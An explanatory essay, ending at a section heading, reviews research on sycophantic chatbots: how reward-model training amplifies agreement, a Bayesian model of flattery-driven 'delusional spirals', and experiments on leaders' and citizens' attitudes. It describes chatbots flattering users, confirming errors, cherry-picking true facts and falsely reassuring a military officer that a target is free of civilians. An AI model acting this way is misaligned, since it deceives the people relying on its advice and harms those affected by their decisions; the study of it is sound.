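# Sycophantic AI advisers and the shared beliefs of small leadership groups

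## Agreeable chatbots and closed circles: the background

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. Researchers at first looked for it mainly in answers to factual questions. Sycophancy also matters when chatbots give advice, because people who run companies, governments and armed forces now try out their plans on them. In TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella cites a 2026 survey of over 9,000 business and human resources managers by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that six in ten executives regularly use AI when making decisions.

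In a typical case, a chief executive might want to buy a smaller competitor. The evening before she meets with five colleagues to decide, she describes the plan to a chatbot and asks for its opinion. The chatbot calls her reasoning sound and adds two arguments she had not thought of. In the morning she presents the plan, including the new arguments. All five colleagues already leaned towards buying, and nobody argues against it.

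The chatbot made a difference only if three things happened: the model agreed with her more than the evidence warranted, its agreement moved her further towards buying or made her more certain, and her shift carried over to the group. Any of these steps can fail. The model may have raised a serious objection, she may have discounted praise from software, or the other five may have been so set on the deal that nothing she said mattered. Like-minded groups made bad decisions long before chatbots existed, so the outcome should be compared with what the same six people would have decided without the chatbot. No published study has measured all three steps together, so the evidence has to be assembled from studies that cover only part of the sequence.

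### Why chatbots agree

Most chatbots go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot picks up the habits that raters like, including agreement.

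The standard early source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from human ratings published by the AI company Anthropic, had a language model label each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness, and checked which features predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

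They also collected 266 misconceptions and set persuasive answers that confirmed the mistake against answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot of the time, preferred the confirming answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the confirming answer still came out ahead in 45% of cases. Human raters mostly preferred the truth too, and less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and they could not look anything up.)

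Ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they tracked went down. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training contributes to it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this stage makes agreement more common and when it makes it rarer. In their idealised account, training reweights every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its reward:

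$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that a model endorses a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and each endorsement earns one point more than each correction. Training raises the share of endorsements to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and to 76% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections earned the extra point instead, training would lower the share to 14% at $\beta = 1$.

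Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreeing replies higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions in which the user pushes towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting for high reward made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

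In their analysis, a model that is nearly certain of the right answer is hardly affected by this pressure, because it produces almost no endorsing answers to amplify. A model can rarely be that certain about whether a chief executive should buy a competitor. The analysis also shows that the bias favours whatever stance the prompt conveys, so an executive who opposed the purchase could also have received support. Six people with the same leaning who each asked separately could get six supporting answers and mistake them for independent confirmation.

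Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens with everyday user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Kompella points out that a company can measure approval immediately but can see the quality of a decision only later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that companies also have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable, since they want products that people enjoy using.

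### What the word covers

"Sycophancy" has become a loose term. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that have applied it to agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they framed a situation. For advice to leaders, it helps to distinguish four behaviours.

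The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreement with a factual error. For example, a chief executive writes that a competitor's market is growing by 20% a year when the true figure is 5%, and the chatbot bases its reply on her number. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model repeats a user's false claim and would otherwise have given a different answer. Anyone who knows the correct figure can catch this kind of sycophancy.

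Validation of actions is harder to catch because there is no figure to check. She mentions that she has kept the finance director out of the discussions, and the reply calls this a sensible way to protect confidentiality. *ELEPHANT* (2025) calls this broader family social sycophancy and defines it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in company. It includes moral endorsement, emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. Executives probably invite it most through their framing. Kompella's example is a prompt that asks the model to explain why selling off a business is correct, which settles the question in advance. Social sycophancy is difficult to measure because, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) explains, there is no right answer for the model to violate. The same is true of most strategic questions.

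A chatbot can also mislead by its choice of true facts. For example, it might accurately describe three acquisitions in the industry that went well and leave out seven that did not. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a "factual sycophant". In the simulation, each round of conversation produces two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A chatbot that reports one of them at random supports a false belief 40% of the time. A chatbot that chooses the evidence to suit a user who has voiced the false belief can support it whenever at least one piece points away from the truth, which happens in 64% of rounds. A user who takes these reports for a fair sample can grow steadily surer of something untrue. If this continues over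 a long exchange, the result is a delusional spiral. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) likewise treats sycophancy as a sampling problem.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) argue that flattering tone should be treated separately from agreement, because a model can disagree while praising too much, or agree without praising at all. They count praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the contribution and the person's expected ability warrant. By this standard, a five-year-old can be congratulated on a simple sum, but an engineer shouldn't be. Most of the excessive praise they found was for the user's output (a "strong, nuanced answer") rather than the user. They also report a survey by Meryl Ye and colleagues (2026) in which experts disagreed about whether many behaviours were sycophantic, but fairly consistently agreed that unwarranted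 praise was.

Praise may be the least dangerous of the four in a boardroom because it is the easiest to notice. An executive can recognize the compliments as flattery and still be influenced by the three success stories.

### Groups that already agree

Older research on group polarization describes how colleagues can influence one another. It finds that discussion among like-minded people moves their average view further in the direction they already favoured. For example, if five people privately rate a deal at six out of ten, where five is neutral, their average may be nearer seven after they meet. The usual explanations are that most of the arguments raised support the shared leaning, and that people like to be seen to share it.

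The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the poor decisions of close-knit groups that value unanimity over testing their plans. Members of these groups keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for consent. Janis drew on cases such as the Kennedy administration's failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

Group polarization is a shift in a group's opinion, and the new opinion may be a good one. Groupthink is a failure to check the group's thinking, which can happen without any shift if everyone arrives with the same bad plan. Conditions in a small closed leadership group favour both. Members often got there by sharing the leader's views, so they have few opposing arguments to pool. They work together every day, and the person whose plan they are discussing may control their careers. Corporate Board Member's *Beware 'AI Think'* calls groupthink "the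 No. 1 board disease" and criticises boards for recruiting directors for their expertise and then suppressing it through pressure for consensus.

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person hears mostly views that match their own. Leaders can end up in one without choosing to. The essay *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* describes executives who get their whole picture of the company from subordinates keen to please them, including cheerful and basically false charts. One reader objected in the essay's discussion that a chief executive can still check beliefs against hard numbers on profit and market share. That seems right for quarterly results, but the numbers are less of a check on a decision whose results take years to appear.

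A chatbot looks like an outsider to this circle because it has no career to protect and no history with anyone in the room. If it mostly repeats the leader's own view, it gives her one more supporting argument, and one that seems independent. But if it raises the objection that all five colleagues kept to themselves, that may be the only dissent she hears. The structure of the group doesn't show which happens more often, so that question needs evidence.

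### Extreme, confident and wrong

People who worry about flattered leaders tend to conflate extremity, confidence and error. Extremity is how far a belief lies from the neutral point in the direction of the person's initial leaning, meaning the side they favoured before taking advice. Confidence is how sure the person is of the belief. Error is how far the belief is from the right answer.

The chief executive's options run from 0 to 100, where 0 means leaving that market, 50 means carrying on as before, and 100 means buying the competitor at almost any price. Her confidence is how likely she thinks it is that the best choice lies within ten points of hers. Suppose events later show that the best choice was 90.

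| | Her position | Extremity (distance from 50) | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 70 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| After chatbot A | 85 | 35 | 60% | 5 |
| After chatbot B | 62 | 12 | 90% | 28 |

Chatbot A made her more extreme and brought her closer to the right answer, without changing her confidence. Chatbot B made her more moderate and much more confident, but moved her further from the right answer. If the best choice had been 55, A would have increased her error and B would have reduced it, so error can't be inferred from the extremity and confidence columns.

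Published experiments differ in what they measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) puts people's choices in 30 tasks on a common scale and tests whether talking to a chatbot makes those choices more extreme or more moderate. Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025) summarises experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which participants stated how strongly they supported gun control and, separately, how certain they were. These questions measure extremity and confidence but not error, since there is no agreed correct degree of support for gun control.

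### Why the question concerns people who direct powerful AI

Any family business can talk itself into a bad purchase, but this kind of mistake matters more among the few people who decide what an AI company builds and releases, or how a state uses AI systems. Their choices affect very many people who have no part in the discussion, and some are hard to reverse. For example, a company cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download. Few people have both the information and the authority to stop these leaders in time. The leaders also have unusually easy access to AI advice, so they may be asking a system for advice about itself.

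Wei Dai raised an early form of this worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a post of December 2018. Dai asked what could go wrong even if AI systems sincerely tried to serve their users. They could give people so much power so quickly that moral development failed to keep up. They could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at a user's request. Dai was writing about human values in general, and the post does not discuss flattery or small groups, but the idea that a helpful system can lead its user astray without hostile intent applies here too. Dai's list of November 2025, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes the unintentional manipulation of humans by AI, next to an entry headed "Power corrupts (or reveals)".

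In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai raises the more practical concern that company leaders and officials will develop or deploy very capable AI without knowing about some of the important problems. A commenter doubted that leaders' beliefs matter much, arguing that a lab leader who became worried enough to slow down would be pressured by investors to speed up again, or lose the job, or lose the race. The reply was that leaders would then be easier to persuade if they held more power and didn't have to answer to investors or markets. If that is right, a shift in a leader's private beliefs matters most where a founder or head of government answers to almost nobody, which is also where colleagues have the least reason to argue.

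## The view that agreeable AI pushes leaders further

The argument for this view is that the effect of agreement builds up over repeated exchanges. When a chatbot agrees with a leader, she becomes more confident and asks a different question, and the chatbot then agrees with whatever that question assumes. After enough rounds, she may hold the belief more firmly than any single answer would have justified, and perhaps in a more extreme form.

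The chief executive might ask a chatbot one evening whether buying the competitor is sensible, and the chatbot says it is. She then asks how high to bid. The chatbot gives a price range and mentions that rivals may be interested, so she asks how to close before they move. An hour later she is asking how to present the deal to a finance director who tends to slow things down. Only her first question leaves much room for the answer "don't buy". She bases each later question on the previous answer, and a chatbot that accepts its user's framing won't revisit that answer.

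United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the same loop in four steps: the user has a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, the user's confidence grows and produces "a bolder, more extreme version of the idea", and the chatbot affirms that version too. The third step involves both greater confidence and a more extreme idea, but the formal model discussed below covers only confidence.

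Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, reproduced the loop in simulated conversations. Their simulated user began by saying that colleagues had not invited him to lunch and that it felt intentional. The user and chatbot then amplified each other's suspicion, which a separate language model scored for paranoia from 1 to 10. The user's replies showed confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur with that kind of user, but not how often it occurs with real users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined logs of real delusional conversations and found that a model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

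Leaders have a particular reason to let the loop continue. As TechTarget points out, they need somewhere private to test an argument before colleagues hear it, and a chatbot offers that. The privacy also means nobody interrupts. A colleague might have answered the opening question differently, but by the time colleagues hear anything, the chief executive has a price range, a timetable and a prepared reply to the finance director.

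### Military commanders and their staffs

The most developed applications of the argument concern armed forces, which are adopting language models for planning and targeting. Jonathan Kwik argues in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) that an assistant that adapts its output to an officer's view aggravates the officer's existing biases in the short term and leads the organisation to trust its AI too much in the long term. Kwik presents both effects as theory. The long-term effect is plausible because officers who keep finding that the system confirms their judgement could easily conclude that it is reliable.

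In an example from the Asser Institute's summary of the article, an assistant tells an officer that a military objective is clear of civilians, when the unwelcome truth is that a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The harm here is a factual error, which doesn't require anyone's beliefs to become more extreme, and the officer may have been quite unsure before asking. The example would fit the feedback argument if the false reassurance also made the officer less likely to ask for another look.

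Kwik recommends changing the models and training the people who use them. Developers can penalise inaccurate agreement. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement, for example by asking who is in a building instead of asking the assistant to confirm that it is empty. Kwik considers this training necessary because developers can never remove sycophancy completely at the design stage. Kwik also wants militaries to have procedures that limit the damage when both measures fail.

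China's military has raised the same concern. In June 2026 its newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", according to Liu Zhen's report *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* in the South China Morning Post. Much like Western writers, the newspaper said that models reinforce a user's prejudices, create "information cocoons" and validate choices already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and predicted more miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

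PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's forces. Lim (2026) observes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that whenever the newspaper discusses AI and command, it repeats the reassurance that machines may sort data and draft options while human commanders keep the decision. A warning about sycophancy fits that position but complicates it. If a machine drafts options to suit the commander's known preference, the commander still decides, but has fewer real alternatives to choose from. The warning is good evidence that an official military newspaper takes the risk seriously, but weak evidence about what happens to commanders' beliefs.

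Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) comes closest to addressing small leadership groups. It begins with the Bay of Pigs and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, cases in which organisations suppressed criticism they claimed to value. It then warns of echo chambers in which people and AI reinforce each other's biases. On this account, the chatbot adds to a weakness the group already had. Because the Bay of Pigs planners went wrong without a chatbot, the chatbot's own contribution is hard to isolate.

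These writers give reasons to expect an effect in a war room or boardroom, but they mostly explain how it would happen. Other work tests that mechanism with a mathematical model of the loop and with experiments that measure people's attitudes before and after a chat.

### The loop as a calculation

To test whether only gullible people fall into such a loop, Chandra and colleagues gave their model an ideally rational user. She revises her belief by exactly as much as each piece of evidence warrants, given what she takes its source to be. If even she can become certain of something false, careful reasoning does not fully protect people from the loop.

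Their example is a user wondering whether vaccines are safe, but the acquisition works equally well. Suppose the deal is bad and the chief executive starts out undecided. In the model, she begins each round of conversation by voicing a view at random according to her current confidence, so if she is 70% sure the deal is good, she speaks in favour of it in 70% of rounds. The chatbot then privately draws two facts about the deal, each 60% likely to point towards the truth, and chooses one to report to her. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

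An impartial chatbot chooses between the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whichever fact will most increase her belief in the view she has just voiced. It cannot tell whether the deal is good and aims only to validate her latest message, so if she changed her mind, it would support the new view. Real chatbots do something similar. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* notes that a chatbot is likely to reply affirmatively whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

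Assume for now that she trusts the chatbot to be impartial. A fact in favour of the deal would turn up three times in five if the deal were good and two times in five if it were bad. Hearing one therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{favourable fact})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{favourable fact})} = \frac{3/5}{2/5} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = 1.5 \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

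An unfavourable fact divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

| Favourable minus unfavourable facts | Odds that the deal is good | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97.5% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations take her from complete indecision to more than 99% confidence. None of them is strong evidence. She assumes the chatbot chose each one at random and, given that assumption, weighs it correctly.

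How easily a chatbot can supply those confirmations depends on what she says to it. When she speaks for the deal, a sycophant limited to true facts can back her in 64% of rounds. When she speaks against it, the same chatbot looks for an unfavourable fact, and reports a favourable one only if both facts happen to be favourable, which occurs in 16% of rounds. If her confidence in the deal is $p$, the chance that the next answer supports it is:

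$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p)$$

When a user is 50% confident in a false belief, the chance that the chatbot's next answer supports it is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Flattery has no average effect on an evenly split user because it pushes her equally in both directions. At 71% confidence the chance reaches 50%, and beyond that point each new answer is more likely than not to push her further into the error. She can get to that point after receiving three more answers that support the belief than oppose it.

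This matters for leaders because they usually lean one way before they consult anyone about a plan. The same settings imply that, if conversations could continue without limit, an undecided user would eventually become 99% sure of the false view in about 15% of conversations with a chatbot that always flatters but never lies, compared with 0.8% for an impartial chatbot. For a user who starts out 69% sure of the false view, the figures are about 42% and 1.7%. Flattery does the most harm to leaders whose initial leaning is wrong, but it helps those whose leaning is right reach the truth sooner.

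### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that flatters in every round. Every user started out 50% confident of the false view. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of that view at any point.

In the basic version, the sycophantic chatbot may invent facts. Almost no conversations with an impartial chatbot ended in a spiral. The rate was already significantly higher when the chatbot flattered the user in one round out of ten, and it rose to half with constant flattery. In that case, no information about the world reaches the user, who becomes sure of whichever view took hold early on.

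Comparing the sycophant with a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user thinks, isolates the effect of the feedback loop. The random chatbot also produced spirals, but fewer than the sycophant at every level. The extra spirals come from the link between what the user says and what she hears next, which the feedback argument depends on.

The model covers two remedies. In the first, developers restrict the chatbot to true statements, which is roughly what companies attempt when they make a chatbot look things up and cite sources. In the second, somebody warns the user that the chatbot may flatter her. The warned user starts by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely, then estimates the rate while also forming a view of the deal.

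| | User who trusts the chatbot | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot from 10% flattering rounds upwards, reaching half of conversations at 100% | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds are flattering |
| Chatbot states only true facts | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot from 10% upwards | Few spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot from 20% upwards |

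A warned user notices when a chatbot that can invent facts flatters her in 60% of rounds or more, because its agreement follows her opinions so closely. She stops trusting it, so her belief stays near 50% and she learns little. Moderate flattery is harder to spot, and flattery that uses only true facts is harder still, because selected facts look much like a fair sample. For warned users, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that could invent facts.

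Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But the remaining danger to a warned user is small. An ideal reasoner whose picture of her source is correct will be 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when there are many users, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a good reason for a company to worry about its customers, but much less of a reason to worry about a few hundred heads of government and chief executives.

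So how much the model should worry leaders depends largely on whether they behave like the trusting user. The simulations support Kwik's proposal to train officers, since a warning prevented most of the spirals, but real users may respond less well than ideal ones. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted and even welcomed it.

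### Facts, outsiders and colleagues

The model's simplifications don't all bias the results in the same direction. One probably makes the simulations understate the danger. The chatbot has only two facts to choose from in each round, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience, while a real acquisition offers dozens. With five facts, a truthful sycophant could support the false view in 92% of rounds, and with ten, in more than 99%.

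The model may overstate how far agreeable AI pushes leaders because it assumes an endless supply of new facts. A hundred rounds use up two hundred independent pieces of evidence, and few business decisions have that many. A real chatbot would soon be rewording earlier points. An ideal reasoner would give the repetitions no weight, so her confidence would level off. A tired executive might count them as new evidence, but her growing confidence would then come from a reasoning error, and the model was meant to explain the effect without such errors.

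Flattery with true facts works best when the evidence is mixed. If four facts in five pointed against the deal, a truthful chatbot choosing between two of them could find a favourable one in only 36% of rounds, too few to sustain the false belief. Many strategic decisions involve mixed evidence, since leaders rarely need a meeting to settle the clear ones.

The user in the model also learns only through the chatbot, whereas a chief executive reads reports and talks to bankers. Suppose she is nearly certain that the deal is good. A hundred answers from the truthful sycophant would give her about 64 favourable facts and 36 unfavourable ones, a surplus of 28 for the deal. A hundred unselected facts would give her 40 favourable and 60 unfavourable, a surplus of 20 against it. She would therefore need about 1.4 unselected facts for every chatbot answer to keep her confidence from rising. If the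 chatbot had five facts to choose from each time, she would need more than four.

One strong piece of evidence can overturn a belief when many weak pieces can't. If, after twelve net confirmations, an audit of the competitor's accounts turns up something 200 times as likely in a bad deal as in a good one, her confidence falls from 99% to 39%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. In its model, sycophantic feedback above a critical level strengthens the user's original perception, but outside evidence strong enough to overcome that feedback reverses the belief. This suggests that the loop is most dangerous where decisive evidence arrives late. An audit comes before the contract is signed, but there is no equivalent for a decision to release a model or start a war.

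United Nations University leaves out these conditions when it calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism. Even the worst chatbot in the simulations, which flattered constantly and invented facts freely, misled only half of its users. Chandra and colleagues also report that the share of users misled fell when users started out closer to the truth.

The model also leaves out other people, so it covers how a chatbot influences a leader but not how the leader influences the group. A chief executive's colleagues could be the outside source that corrects her, or they could repeat her view back to her as the chatbot does. Chandra and colleagues note that subordinates have long flattered their superiors, and that friends of equal standing can keep worsening each other's moods by validating every complaint. They hope others will extend the model to such cases.

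The question in the model has only two possible answers, so the user can become surer that the deal is good but can't decide to pay twice as much for it. The model can therefore show runaway confidence but not increasingly extreme positions, which have been studied only in experiments with people.

### Experiments on political attitudes

The main experimental support for this view is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a paper from November 2026, still cites it as a preprint.

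*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment, the first by Rathje and colleagues, in which 1,083 people in the United States were each assigned to one of four short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the conversations were about gun control. In one, the researchers told the chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. In another, they told it to question the participant's beliefs and open them to other perspectives. In the third, they gave it no instructions, so that it represented the default model. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their support and certainty before and after the conversation.

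The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini and dropped the default model. It split the agreeing chatbots into a version that gave facts and one that only validated, and the disagreeing chatbots into a version that gave facts and one that only disagreed.

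Talking to the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04, according to figures Iyer quotes. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues confirm in their abstract that it reduced both extremity and certainty.

These shifts are small. On the 0-to-100 scale of the acquisition example, a shift of 2.68 points would take the chief executive from 70 to about 73, which would be unlikely to change a board's vote. But the shifts followed one brief conversation, on subjects most adults have heard argued many times. A leader forming a view of an unfamiliar company might move further, or she might move less if she knows the industry and has money at stake.

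Whether the shifts accumulate matters more, because the feedback argument predicts that they do. The experiments measured attitudes before and after a single conversation, so the results support one turn of the loop but don't show whether a second would add to it. Ten conversations with the full effect each time would add up to 27 points, but the tenth could just as well add nothing if the participant had already heard every argument on her side.

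The third experiment helps explain why attitudes moved. When the chatbots supplied facts, participants who talked to the agreeing one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeing one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, there was no such difference, although validation still made the conversation more enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on personal conflicts and had a related result. Lee told reporters that the chatbot's tone did not affect the results when the content stayed the same, according to Fortune (2026).

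This fits the model of Chandra and colleagues well. Their truthful sycophant misleads only through its choice of facts, without warmth or compliments, and the experiments suggest that real people are also swayed by which facts they are shown. The experiments also suggest that validation may play a role that the model leaves out. If people enjoy being agreed with, they will come back for more rounds of conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to interact with them over the disagreeable ones.

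The participants also resembled the model's trusting user more than its warned one. They regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though both had been instructed to take a side. Giving leaders a chatbot that argues back may therefore not protect them. Such chatbots did moderate people's views in the experiments, though a more moderate view is not always a better one, and participants could not switch to another chatbot. An executive who thinks a chatbot is biased can.

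Sycophantic chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. For a leader, this could matter as much as the shift in attitude. A leader who has become surer of her own intelligence has a reason to discount colleagues who disagree with her, on this decision and on unrelated ones. Rathje and colleagues did not test whether participants then listened less to other people, so this link to the group remains a guess.

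The result that fits this view least well is that the default model, ordinary GPT-4o, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. With roughly 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The default model may also have given a balanced account of gun control, a subject on which an AI company has good reason to avoid taking sides. Companies have less reason to train for balance on whether a particular chief executive should buy a competitor.

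The experiments therefore show what a chatbot does when told to agree. Leaders can unintentionally give that instruction whenever they ask for the case in favour of a plan they already like. But it would be wrong to apply the 2.68 points to every executive who asks an ordinary chatbot a neutral question. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where participants made choices instead of reporting political attitudes, advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot on average moved them away from their initial leanings.

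## The view that AI advice informs more than it flatters

A chatbot can praise a plan and still mention a problem its user had overlooked. On this view, the problem matters more than the praise, because people who favour a plan have usually thought of the reasons for it but few of the reasons against it.

Suppose the chief executive tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards buying the competitor, and it gives her five points for the deal and three against. If she had already thought of four of the five points in favour and none of the three against, she has learned one reason to buy and three reasons not to. If the points are about equally strong, she should become less keen, however warmly the chatbot praised her thinking. A more flattering chatbot might give her seven points for and two against. If two of the seven were new to her, along with both points against, the new arguments would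 cancel out and her view should stay the same.

The main evidence for this view is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. Their two chatbots gave supporting and opposing points in roughly these ratios, and people's choices changed much as the example suggests.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each person made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. For example, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or forecast a company's earnings. Most tasks paid real money. The researchers took all 30 from an earlier study so that they could not pick tasks to suit a result.

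Participants read about a decision and said which of two directions they were leaning in. Some then made their final choice immediately, while others first talked to one of two chatbots for two and a half to four minutes. One chatbot, called the default model here, imitated ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus one to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chat began with a prewritten message describing the task and the participant's leaning, which about 86% of participants sent unedited.

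To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that each favour one side of one of the 30 decisions. A language model then read every conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. On a sample of conversations, the model agreed with human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Conlon and Schwardmann report that the default model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. Their regression table implies a smaller gap of 14 points, with the model raising a given consideration about 40% of the time when the consideration supported the user and about 26% of the time when it opposed the user. The figure of 29 is the sum of two such gaps, one for each side of the decision. The model was sycophantic by either measure. In an average conversation, 62% of the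 considerations it raised were supportive, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks.

Even so, the default model moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). After a chat with the default model, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts.

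Two of the published conversations show how this can happen. In one task, three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth and is then split equally. Each dollar returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it, though the group gains overall. One participant who leaned towards giving little talked to the default model, which called holding back tempting, pointed out that everyone ends up with less if all three do it, and worked through the payoffs when asked. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after talking to the more sycophantic version, which praised the participant's past experience as a guide and offered no reason to give.

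### Less extreme but more confident

After each choice, participants rated how certain they were that it was the best one for them and that the best choice lay on a particular side of a threshold. The second rating shows whether they had become surer of their initial leaning. The table gives changes relative to no chat, measured in standard deviations.

| | Default model | More sycophantic version |
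|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of the two sides | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be zero) |
| Error, on the seven tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (could be zero) |
| Certainty about the choice, on those seven tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the choice, on the other 23 tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Certainty that the initial leaning was right | −0.05 (could be zero) | +0.12 |

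The default model made people's choices less extreme and made them more confident. On tasks with a correct answer, at least some of this confidence was justified, because their errors shrank. On the other tasks, nobody can check whether it was justified. A person who became surer about how much to give a stranger may have thought the question through, or may just have enjoyed hearing that the decision was sensible.

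The more sycophantic version is more worrying. Participants who used it made choices about as extreme as they would have made without a chat, but they became more confident in those choices and in their initial leaning, with little or no gain in accuracy. A study that recorded only choices would have missed this effect. An executive affected this way would propose about the same price for the competitor as before and be harder to talk out of it.

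Participants also guessed what other people would choose. After a chat with the default model, the two sides' guesses were 0.11 standard deviations closer together, so people were slightly less inclined to assume that others shared their leaning. This could help leadership groups, where members often take silence for agreement, although the participants never met one another.

### Checks and exceptions

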